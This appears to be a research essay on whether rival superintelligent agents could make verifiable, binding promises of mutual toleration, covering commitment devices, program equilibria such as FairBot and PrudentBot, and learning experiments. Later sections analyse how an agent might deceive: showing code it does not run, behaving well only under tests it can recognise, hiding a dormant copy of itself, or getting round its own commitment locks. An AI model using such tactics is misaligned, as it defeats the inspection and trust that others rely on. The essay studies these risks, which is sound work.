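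| A's device | B: flexible | B: tough | B: no device, tolerates | B: no device, suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No device, tolerates** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **No device, suppresses** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a flexible rival, A gets 2 by being flexible and at most 1 otherwise. Against a rival that is tough, or that suppresses without a device, A gets 1 by being flexible and cannot get more. Against a rival that tolerates without a device, A gets 3 by being flexible, which is again the most A can get. Being flexible is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better. The same holds for B, so both being flexible is an equilibrium, and each gets 2.

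Mutual toughness is also an equilibrium. If B is tough, A gets 1 by being flexible, being tough or suppressing without a device, and 0 by tolerating without a device. A therefore can't gain by switching from toughness, and neither can B. The table has five equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In one, both agents are flexible. In the other four, each agent is either tough or suppresses without a device, and both get 1.

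These bad equilibria are fragile, because an agent that sees any chance of meeting a flexible rival does better on average by being flexible itself. This assumes the devices make no mistakes. Suppose A's flexible device mistakes a tough rival for a flexible one 1% of the time, and devices make no other errors. Against a tough rival, A now gets 0.99 on average by being flexible and 1 by being tough. Being flexible is still better on average if A thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that its rival is flexible, but if A is almost certain that its rival is tough, it does better by being tough.

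Because of how 9-tsiak's promise is worded, two agents could both make it and still fail each other's test. The flexible device avoids this problem. A flexible lawyer's rule is to cooperate with lawyers of its own type, so two such lawyers pass each other's test. The rule can safely refer to the lawyer's own type because each lawyer's type is fixed before either acts.

The difficulty is deciding who counts as the same type. Suppose a second firm offers lawyers who cooperate only with one another. When a client of the first firm faces a client of the second, each gets 1, even though both hired lawyers to cooperate. Agents that design their promises separately could fail in the same way if each recognizes only promises worded like its own.

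The flexible device also suppresses any rival without a device, even one that would have tolerated it, in which case it takes 3 and leaves the rival with 0. In this game it can't spare only the tolerant rivals, because it has no way to identify them. If it tolerated every rival without a device, an agent could get 3 by coming without one and suppressing, so two flexible agents would no longer be in equilibrium. A peaceful agent that has promised nothing therefore gets no protection. That would include the biological civilizations that 9-tsiak separately agreed to spare.

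### What devices can achieve

The lawyers' table shows that devices can produce mutual toleration in a game played only once. Kalai and colleagues' *commitment folk theorem* extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of acts. Each such game has a device space whose equilibria include every payoff pair that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach the pair by some joint plan, which may involve chance, and the pair must give each player at least as much as that player could get if the other did its worst. In the toleration game this minimum is 1, so mutual toleration easily qualifies. The theorem is named after a well-known result about repeated games, in which players reach the same payoffs by punishing one another in later rounds, which devices make unnecessary.

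The commitments in the theorem are *voluntary*, meaning that a player can refuse to commit and keep its plans private. For each act in the original game, a player has a neutral device that takes that act whatever the other player chooses. The other player's devices respond in the same way to every neutral device, so their response cannot depend on which act it will take. Refusing may still leave a player worse off, as it does the agent that tolerates without a device.

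A game over an indivisible prize shows how the proof works. If both players fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, neither gets anything. Fighting is better whatever the other does, so without devices both fight. Players who met repeatedly could average 5 each by taking turns giving way, but players who meet once cannot take turns.

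In the theorem's device space, each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. Suppose both submit the same plan, which gives each player the prize half the time. The devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, A fights and B gives way. Otherwise, B fights and A gives way. If B picks its number at random, with every value equally likely, then every result is equally likely whatever A picks, so A cannot rig the draw. If the players submit different plans, both devices use the fallback act, which here is to fight. Each player expects 5 by following the plan and 2 by departing from it.

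The device then has to bind the player that loses the draw. That player gets 0 by giving way and would now get 2 by fighting, but its device gives way anyway.

The theorem allows many unfair agreements as well as fair ones. In the toleration game, the agents could agree that half the time both will tolerate, and the other half A will suppress while B tolerates. A would expect 2.5 and B only 1, the same as B gets from mutual suppression. B cannot do better by refusing, so this too is an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a narrower set of devices might allow only efficient or fair outcomes, but someone would have to choose that set.

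Choosing an equilibrium is like choosing a contract at a real estate office that has a large stock of them. A buyer and a seller can each sign any contract, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would probably sign different contracts without talking first, but would probably settle on one if they could talk, even if nothing they said was binding. Superintelligences that can communicate could do the same, though each would still prefer the contract that favors it.

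### Whether learning agents find the commitment

Agents may not reach a good equilibrium even when one provably exists. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could learn to make such commitments. Each agent used small neural networks that learned by trial and error to increase the agent's own long-term reward. In every round, each agent proposed an action, saw all the proposals, and then decided whether to commit to the joint plan. If every agent committed, the environment carried out the plan; otherwise, they all acted freely.

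This procedure avoids the circle because the agents accept or reject a definite plan, like a buyer and a seller considering the same contract. They also don't have to reveal their strategies to each other, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage over devices that respond to other devices.

The learning method accounted for how an agent's proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version, the agents had access to each other's decision rules during training, and in another they had to estimate those rules. Zhu and colleagues also tested a penalty for joint plans that left any agent worse off than it would have been acting freely. They compared their method with independent learning, with a mediator trained to increase the agents' total reward, and with contracts that moved rewards between agents. They averaged each method's results over ten runs.

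The first test was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the toleration game's payoffs, each reduced by 3. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it with a probability close to 1. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to 0, so they were cooperating because of the commitment and had not become less selfish. Independent learners and those with contracts soon settled on mutual defection. The mediator came second when it only had to maximize total reward, but a version that also had to respect the agents' incentives settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

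The trained agents accepted plans for mutual cooperation and rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other defected. They would also commit to plans in which they defected while the other cooperated.

Another test was closer to a dispute over territory. Two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four squares and moved one square at a time for 16 steps. At each step, an agent gained 1 point for every square it had advanced from its own end and lost 2 for every square its rival had advanced. Each agent scored higher by advancing, whatever the other did, but if both crossed the whole row, each lost 3 points per step. Agents using the new method learned to stay at their own ends and scored about 0. Agents using the other methods did not learn to do this.

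Zhu and colleagues also tried a game in which no single round offered a deal both agents would want. In each round, one agent could gain 2 while the other lost 1, or both could get 0. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained an average of 0.5 per round.

The results were weaker in larger groups. Agents could contribute to a common pool whose value grew by half, but each did better by letting the others contribute. The table gives averages over five runs, all with the penalty for harmful plans. The maximum assumes that each agent can contribute one unit and all share the enlarged pool equally.

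| Agents | Rate of agreement | Total gain | Maximum total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 |

In tests of Zhu and colleagues' method, the total gain fell from nearly all of the maximum with two or three agents to about 80% with five and 73% with ten. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well because agreement stayed above 99%, but the larger groups often agreed on plans in which some agents contributed little or nothing. Training time also rose from 4 hours with two agents to 32 with ten.

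The experiments are good evidence that selfish learners can discover conditional commitments when they already have the means to make them, but weaker evidence about rivals that face a single decisive contest. The agents could learn from failed deals over 10,000 training iterations, which a superintelligence negotiating its own survival could not do. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium, and Zhu and colleagues introduced the penalty partly because agents might not explore enough to find anything better. Agents could still reject any plan, but the penalty steered their proposals toward plans that benefited everyone.

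### Where binding devices come from

The environment in these experiments enforced every joint commitment, so no agent could break one. Kalai and colleagues likewise treat their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which could exist in practice. They ask whether an outside body would build the devices or the players would develop their own, perhaps along with a language for describing their commitments. Superintelligences, with no courts to rely on, would have to build devices they could not later switch off.

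They would also have to see each other's devices. The lawyers in the example know each other's type, but if tough lawyers could pass as flexible, their clients would get 3 against flexible opponents, who would get 0. Economists have disagreed about how much hidden delegation can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite an argument from 1985 that it cannot really change a game's equilibrium and another from 1993 that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, it can change the payoffs drastically. A flexible lawyer, however, cannot follow its rule without knowing the other lawyer's type.

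## Checking the other agent's promise by reading its code

Two agents can make their promises visible by handing their decisions to computer programs that read each other's code before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a stable outcome of this arrangement a *program equilibrium*, meaning a pair of programs where neither agent would do better by submitting a different one. Programs are commitment devices, and the commitment folk theorem shows that such devices can support mutual toleration in a single encounter. But each program needs a way to test whether the other agent has made the same promise. It could compare the two programs' texts, look for a proof of how the other program will act, or run the other program and see what it does.

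### Comparing the texts

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Tennenholtz in 2004 both described a program that tolerates exact copies of itself and suppresses every other program. To make the comparison, the program needs access to its own text. Programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code, so the program doesn't have to contain an endless series of nested copies.

If both agents submit this program, each gets 2 in the toleration game. If one agent switches to any other program, the two programs no longer match, so its rival suppresses it and it gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

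But the test is very brittle. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs suppress each other, even though a comment has no effect on what a program does. The same happens if one agent writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. The two firms of lawyers had the same trouble. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques" in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

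An agent could add a list of other texts it will accept. It would have to work out in advance which programs would tolerate it in return, and a program from an unknown civilization would not be on the list.

### Looking for a proof

FairBot, the main program that Barasz and colleagues study, searches for a proof that the other program will tolerate it, however that program's code is worded. If FairBot finds a proof, it tolerates the other program. Otherwise, it suppresses it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can prove facts about what programs do because logicians can encode programs as numbers.

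FairBot tolerates another program only after proving in PA that the program will tolerate it, so no suppressor can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements. An agent facing FairBot therefore gets 2 by tolerating it and at most 1 by suppressing it.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two programs tolerate each other. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This case is harder to predict because each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to suppress. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, got the answer wrong at first.

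Let *P* be any statement that PA can express. Write □*P* for the statement "PA has a proof of *P*", and PA ⊢ *P* for the fact that such a proof exists. *Löb's theorem* is then:

If PA ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then PA ⊢ *P*.

In words, if PA can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then PA can prove *P* itself. This is surprising because assuming that anything provable is true seems harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", PA could also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false. So PA can show that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

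The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a self-referential sentence. For any *P*, logicians can construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". Suppose PA proves □*P* → *P*. The argument has four steps:

1. If *S* is provable, so is the equivalent statement "if *S* is provable, then *P*". PA can also confirm that *S* is provable by checking its proof. Together these give a proof of *P*, so PA proves □*S* → □*P*.
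2. PA also proves □*P* → *P* by assumption, so it proves □*S* → *P*.
3. But □*S* → *P* is equivalent to *S*, so PA has now proved *S*.
4. PA can check that proof, so it proves □*S*. With step 2, this gives *P*.

Now take two FairBots in different programming languages. Let *A* be the statement "FairBot 1 tolerates FairBot 2" and *B* the statement "FairBot 2 tolerates FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

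1. FairBot 2 tolerates FairBot 1 if it finds a proof that FairBot 1 will tolerate it. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □*A* → *B*. For the same reason it proves □*B* → *A*.
2. Therefore, if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
4. It follows that PA proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and they tolerate each other.

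This answers Smith's objection for agents of this kind. If two agents each intend only to match the other, they could both tolerate or both suppress. A FairBot tolerates if it finds a proof that the other will tolerate, and suppresses only by default. This asymmetry leads two FairBots to tolerate each other. The two programs can use different axioms, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

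Two copies of a program that tolerates unless it can prove that the other will suppress it end up suppressing each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with the two acts swapped. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also settled the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot, its mirror image. In their proof system, swapping the names of the two acts turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must take opposite acts against each other. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, FairBot suppresses and the other program tolerates. The parties to a toleration promise should therefore require positive evidence of toleration instead of giving each other the benefit of the doubt.

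The evidence also has to show how the rival will treat the agent doing the checking. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which tolerates any program that tolerates FairBot. A program that tolerates only that particular FairBot can pass JustBot's test and then suppress JustBot. An agent runs the same risk if it checks only whether its rival tolerates similar agents.

### Whether to protect those who tolerate everyone

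FairBot tolerates a program that tolerates everyone, even suppressors. In the toleration game, FairBot then gets 2 but would get 3 by suppressing. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot tolerates another program only if it can prove that the program will both tolerate PrudentBot and suppress a program that always suppresses. Unconditional tolerators fail the second requirement, so PrudentBot suppresses them. It tolerates FairBots and other PrudentBots, and no suppressor can exploit it.

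PrudentBot needs stronger axioms to check how its rival treats suppressors. FairBot suppresses a program that always suppresses, but only because it fails to find a proof that the program will tolerate it. To prove that this search will fail, PrudentBot has to prove that PA is consistent, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

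The program also has to examine how its rival treats third parties. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't tell FairBot from an unconditional tolerator by looking only at how each would treat it, because Peano arithmetic can prove that FairBot will return the program's toleration.

Barasz and colleagues argue for suppressing unconditional tolerators with an example they admit is facetious. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet you feel no duty to repay the virus by spreading it. The virus cannot base its behavior on a prediction of yours, but if it could, they say, you might well negotiate with it.

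This is a good reason not to treat every harmless process as a party to a bargain. It is a weaker reason to exclude agents that are peaceful on principle, or civilizations too young to have promised anything. Their conduct doesn't depend on anyone's predictions either, but many agents would still care about these agents and civilizations. Barasz and colleagues note that if you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

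A better argument for PrudentBot is that if promisers protect everyone who is peaceful, nobody has an incentive to guard against suppressors. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those that scored higher became more common. In most runs, a version of FairBot ended up coexisting with unconditional tolerators, which scored just as well. But a program that always suppresses could easily exploit a population made up entirely of unconditional tolerators, whereas none of the eight programs could do better against FairBot than FairBot itself.

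However, suppressing harmless agents may provoke others. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two programs of this kind behave differently, some third program will tolerate one and suppress the other. So no program is best against every opponent, and a strong agent could refuse to tolerate any agent that suppresses harmless ones. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs with arbitrary grudges would arise naturally, but a wish to protect harmless agents is hardly arbitrary.

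Under a toleration promise, agents that tolerate others unconditionally aren't entitled to toleration in return, but no one is obliged to suppress them. Parties that want to protect these agents can add a separate term. A program that reads code could carry out that term because, unlike the flexible lawyer, it can recognize a peaceful rival.

### Running the other program

An agent might skip the proofs and run its rival's program to see what it does. But if both agents do this, each simulation contains a simulation of the other, and neither ever finishes. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) describes a solution he proposed in 2019. With a small probability *ε*, his program tolerates its rival without running the rival's program. Otherwise, it simulates how the rival's program would act against it and copies that action.

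When two of these programs meet, each run in the chain of simulations has a chance *ε* of tolerating without simulating further, which ends the chain. The program one level up then copies that act, and so does each program above it. Both programs therefore tolerate with certainty, even if *ε* is tiny. A smaller *ε* requires more computation, because the chain contains 1/*ε* program runs on average, or 100 if *ε* is 1%.

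A large *ε* makes the program easy to exploit. In the toleration game, a program that always suppresses gets 3 against Oesterheld's program with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + 2*ε*. Tolerating Oesterheld's program gives 2, so suppressing it does no better unless *ε* is above one half. With *ε* at 1%, the suppressor averages 1.02.

Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes loses to a suppressor. A 1% risk may be acceptable when the stakes are small, but in a decisive contest it is a 1% chance of tolerating an enemy that will take everything. The agent could lower *ε* further if it could run the longer simulations this requires. It would also need enough computing power to simulate a rival that might be larger than itself.

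### Whether the tests recognize one another

Agents that design their promises separately may choose different tests. Oesterheld asked whether such programs would still tolerate one another, and included another program from work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. That program searches for a proof that "if I tolerate the other program, it will tolerate me". This is easier to prove than FairBot's condition, because it doesn't require proving that the other program will tolerate no matter what. The table compares the five programs.

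| Program | When it tolerates another program | Treatment of unconditional tolerators | Risk of tolerating a suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | The two texts are identical | Suppresses | None |
| FairBot | It proves that the other will tolerate it | Tolerates | None |
| Conditional proof | It proves that the other will tolerate it if it tolerates the other | Tolerates | None |
| PrudentBot | It proves that the other will tolerate it and will suppress constant suppressors | Suppresses | None |
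| Simulation | The other tolerates it in a trial run, or a random draw with chance *ε* comes up | Tolerates | *ε* |

The copy-only program is incompatible with all the others. But Oesterheld proves that any two of the other four tolerate each other and form an equilibrium, provided PrudentBot's test is loosened. The simulation program tolerates even a constant suppressor with probability *ε*, so a strict PrudentBot would suppress it. PrudentBot therefore has to tolerate programs that suppress constant suppressors with at least a set probability below 1. If that threshold is 99%, it will tolerate a simulation program whose *ε* is 1% but suppress one whose *ε* is 2%.

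If PA can prove that the simulation program will tolerate FairBot, FairBot tolerates the simulation program. The simulation program then tolerates FairBot, either outright or by copying FairBot's choice. A proof that the simulation program tolerates FairBot would therefore make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem PA can prove it.

This is encouraging because agents with different designs and different ways of checking can count as having made the same promise. But the result covers only the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game with several good outcomes, the programs would also have to agree on which one to aim for. Barasz and colleagues leave open both this bargaining problem and the question of how three or more programs would divide a prize.

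### Agents with limited computation

FairBot, as described so far, may search forever. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small for any relevant proof, two copies suppress each other. Critch proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that they tolerate each other once *k* is large enough.

He extends the result to agents with different code and different search limits. An agent counts as fair if it tolerates its rival whenever there is a short enough proof that the rival will tolerate it. The permitted proof length grows with the length of the rival's code. Under some technical conditions on the proof system, any two fair agents tolerate each other if both search limits are high enough.

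But "high enough" could be impractically high. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (September 2026) lists the size of *k* as an open problem and asks whether it grows at most polynomially with the length of the agents' code. Until someone answers this, the theorem shows that a limited agent can verify such a promise in principle, but not that any real agent could do so in practice.

The published proof also had a gap. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found it in 2026 while auditing a list of open problems for him, and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

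The Lean formalization runs to about 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of it, but this doesn't weaken the result, because Lean accepts only valid steps. Human readers still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions capture the intended ideas. The gap in Critch's proof went unnoticed for years, so the machine check is a good reason to be more confident that two bounded FairBots would tolerate each other.

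The case for PrudentBot is weaker because it has to prove that its rival would fail to find grounds for tolerating a suppressor. For a bounded program, proving that a search will fail can be harder than running the search. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof won't always fit within the search's own length limit, and nobody knows how much longer it has to be. With unlimited time, PrudentBot can use stronger axioms, but a bounded version can only search for longer proofs. So FairBot's simpler promise is also easier to verify.

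### Language models as readers of code

Programs that prove theorems about each other are still far from the AI systems people build. Most of these systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that other agents can't interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) proposed having agents act through short programs instead, with a language model reading the opponent's program and writing a response.

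In Lin and colleagues' method, one agent's program stays fixed while a language model writes a program to play against it. The model then revises its program using the score in the game and the results of tests that check whether the code runs. The agents take turns doing this. The researchers report that the method worked in several simple coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, where agents on a grid have to work together to collect food.

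Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models in this way. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how the models performed when each agent could see the other's source code. They mainly used games that can be written as a payoff table, like the toleration game. They relied on the models to reason from prompts, without the feedback from scores and code tests.

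This work makes it more plausible that agents could read each other's promises without formal proofs. But success at coordination is weak evidence that toleration promises would work. In a coordination game, an agent that understands its partner's program usually has no reason to betray that partner, whereas in the toleration game an agent always gains by suppressing its rival if the rival's act is fixed. A language model's reading is also a judgment, not a proof, and a rival could write code to mislead it, so FairBot's guarantee against exploitation would no longer hold.

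### When the code shown is not the code that runs

All of these results assume that each agent sees the program its rival will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. An agent could show its rival a FairBot and then run a program that always suppresses. Even a program's real source code may not show everything the program does. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source.

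Duclaux and colleagues study agents that receive only partial information about each other's programs. They say an agent has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but acts differently. If both agents can do this, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. In the toleration game, that means mutual suppression, because if both were tolerating, either could switch to a look-alike program that suppresses, and its rival would see no difference and go on tolerating.

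So agents must reveal something about themselves that would have to change if their conduct changed, however much else they reveal. Testing in trial situations may not meet this standard, because an agent can behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter betrayal only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real interaction. This is a particular difficulty for a toleration promise, because the promise matters when the agent has won outright, and a superintelligence might be able to tell a simulated victory from a real one.

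However, an agent can tolerate a rival without being certain which program it is. Duclaux and colleagues tested their eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, varying how much information they had about their rivals. The information came from signals that reflected either how similarly two programs behaved or how similar their code was. *Transparency*, from 0 to 1, was the share of an agent's uncertainty about its rival's identity that a signal removed. Each program also had a level of *caution*, the minimum probability it required that its rival was a program it would tolerate.

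At a caution level of 80%, with signals based on behavior, mutual suppression was the only equilibrium outcome when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full toleration appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 50%, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behavior and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

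These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full toleration, but there is no single threshold. The simulations also let successful programs spread over many encounters, which can't happen in a single decisive contest. The link between caution and transparency is more relevant to such a contest, because an agent that could lose everything to a false promise has good reason to be very cautious, and so would need to see almost all of its rival's program.

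### Secrets that honest agents want to keep

Even an agent with nothing to hide about its intentions may not want to be inspected. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 will refuse.

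Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places in its defenses is weak. Country 1 won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew the location, it would attack. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the war happens even though both sides would have preferred a settlement.

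DiGiovanni and Clifton propose commitment devices that disclose information only to a rival with a suitable device. For example, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1's device committed it to a fair division and no attack. Otherwise, country 2 would reveal nothing and punish country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible outcome, including any Pareto optimal one, that gives each agent at least what it could expect if punished.

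Conditional disclosure solves a narrower problem than the one facing a toleration promise. Fearon gave private information and the temptation to break a deal as separate reasons for war. Conditional disclosure addresses the first, but it assumes that each side can see the other's device, that no device can break its commitment, and that nobody can disclose false information. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on how well agents with such abilities could cooperate.

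Their abstract devices also respond only to particular other devices, so they have the same weakness as the copy-only program. Their more flexible version, based on Oesterheld's simulation program, comes close to the same equilibria. If two promisers already trust each other's code, this version could help them share facts about their strength, which they would need to agree on the loser's share.

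### From a program's output to an agent's conduct

In these models, a program takes its rival's code as input and outputs one of two actions. A superintelligence would receive observations over thousands or millions of years and could act in countless ways. A proof that it will tolerate a rival would have to cover every situation it might meet, including ones nobody foresaw when it promised. The proof would also need a formal definition of what it means to leave another agent room to pursue its values.

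Even an agent that keeps to its rule can do harm if it is wrong about the world. Levine gives the example of a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. The drone follows its program and leaves the pizza in traffic. Similarly, a superintelligence that had sincerely promised to leave its rival's star system alone might dismantle it because its records listed the system as empty.

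No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, so an agent that wants others to trust it would have to make itself easy to analyze. It could let a small program that others can check decide how to treat its rival. But they would also need to verify that this program controls the rest of the agent, which would again require proving something about the whole agent.

The agent may also change after its rival has read its code. Critch observes that these programs benefit from a decision before making it, because the benefit comes from the rival's prediction. Once the rival has read the code and committed to toleration, the agent would gain by replacing its program. The models rule this out by assuming that neither program changes until both have acted. For a toleration promise, the delay between reading and acting could be very long, and the winner may have rewritten itself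 many times by then.

A careful rival could demand a proof that covers every later version of the agent's code. The code would then have to restrict how the agent may modify itself, and each new version would have to keep that restriction. But the proof applies to the agent's behavior only while the machine runs that code. Once the agent has won, it controls the machine, and the rival can no longer inspect what the machine runs.

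## Keeping the promise once the other side is powerless

When an agent has won and nobody can inspect or punish it, only something in the agent itself can make it keep its promise. Philosophers discuss this problem using a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a traveller is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal after they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying. Once they reach the city, the traveller has what she wanted from the driver, and paying would only make her $1,000 poorer.

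A traveller who knows in advance that she won't pay can't honestly promise to, so the driver almost always leaves her behind and she loses $990,000 on average. A traveller who does pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver mistakes her for a liar 1% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the driver's trust as a matter of degree. Even an agent there that gets a ride 30% of the time and pays nothing for it expects to lose $700,000.

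The driver doesn't need to be nearly so perceptive. The ride is worth a thousand times its price, so paying is the better policy if she predicts correctly just over half the time. The toleration game requires better predictions. Suppose B acts first and tolerates A only if it predicts that A will tolerate it in return. If B's predictions are right with probability *a*, an agent that keeps its word expects 1 + *a* and one that breaks it expects 3 − 2*a*, so keeping its word is better if *a* is above two thirds.

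Before the ride, any traveller would like to be someone who pays, but afterwards she has no obvious reason to pay. A winner is in the same position. It might keep its promise because it can no longer break it, because keeping it is rational, or because it wants to.

### Taking away the option

An agent could rewrite itself before the contest so that it cannot later suppress a rival that has made the promise. The simplest rewrite leaves its goals unchanged and adds a mechanism that forces it to comply, whatever it prefers at the time. MacIntosh considers this as one reading of what Gauthier meant by a constrained maximizer's disposition to cooperate. On this reading, the disposition could be a dead man's switch or a compulsion induced by hypnosis.

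A lock of this kind is worth having only if it is permanent, since no rival would trust one that the agent could remove. But as MacIntosh points out, the agent's reason for wanting the lock disappears once the lock has persuaded the other side to cooperate. From then on, the agent would be better off without it, so a superintelligence that won would have a strong motive to find a way around its own lock.

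It is hard to say what would have to be irreversible. An agent that deletes its own ability to suppress promisers could still write a new program that lacks the restriction, restore itself from an old backup, or pay someone else to do the suppressing. The restriction has to cover everything the agent builds, hires or leaves running. It also has to survive every later rewrite, including those the agent makes for unrelated reasons, such as running faster.

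Even that may come too late. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers agents that redesign themselves to be easier to read because they expect to gain from being trusted. Before the redesign, such an agent might change something in its surroundings, and others could then examine the agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong. For example, it could hide a copy of its old self with instructions to wake up after the victory.

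An agent could also rely on devices outside itself. The same essay mentions companies that invest in assets that have no other use, armies whose mobilization is too costly to reverse, and a Soviet nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could reportedly trigger. Rivals can understand such devices without reading anyone's mind. However, the devices follow crude rules, and unusual weather has almost caused mistaken nuclear launches. A tripwire might guard the border of a star system, but it couldn't judge whether the winner had left the inhabitants enough room to pursue their values. The winner would also have a very long time to study the tripwire.

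A self-rewrite is more stable if it changes what the agent wants. An agent that no longer wants to suppress promisers has no motive to undo the change, so its power to rewrite itself is much less dangerous.

### Building a successor together

Two rivals that can't trust each other's rewrites could build a third agent from scratch while both watch. They would write the promise into its goals and then give it their resources. Once the successor is stronger than both of them, neither can win, and the agent that holds power wants to keep the promise. The successor could simply protect the territory that each side has agreed to leave the other, instead of pursuing a merged set of goals as in a value handshake.

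Neither party will want to hand over everything first, but they can use Schelling's method of transferring resources in small installments. Suppose each starts with 50 units, and both hand the successor one unit at a time. If one stops, the other stops too and has risked only one unit. After 17 rounds the successor has 34 units and each party has 33, so it can resist either of them alone. After 26 rounds it has 52 units, more than the two combined.

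This assumes that strength is proportional to resources and that a lead of one unit isn't decisive. If such a lead is decisive, a party could win by skipping a single payment. Smaller installments reduce this risk but don't remove it. The transfers also have to be final, because a party that keeps a secret way to switch off the successor hasn't really given anything up.

Like a single agent, the successor must keep its promise when it later rewrites itself. But it has an advantage over an agent that has locked itself, because the successor never had an older goal that the promise frustrates.

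*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* examines a more limited version, in which agents jointly build an arbitrator that only checks whether their commitments are sincere. If several agents of similar ability help build it, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased the result. However, an arbitrator that inspects minds would have to be far more capable than the agents it checks, and keep growing as they grew. The essay notes that researchers still can't explain most of what a nematode worm does from the wiring of its 302 neurons. Running the arbitrator might use more resources than the agents gain from their deals, although they may need it only during an unstable early period.

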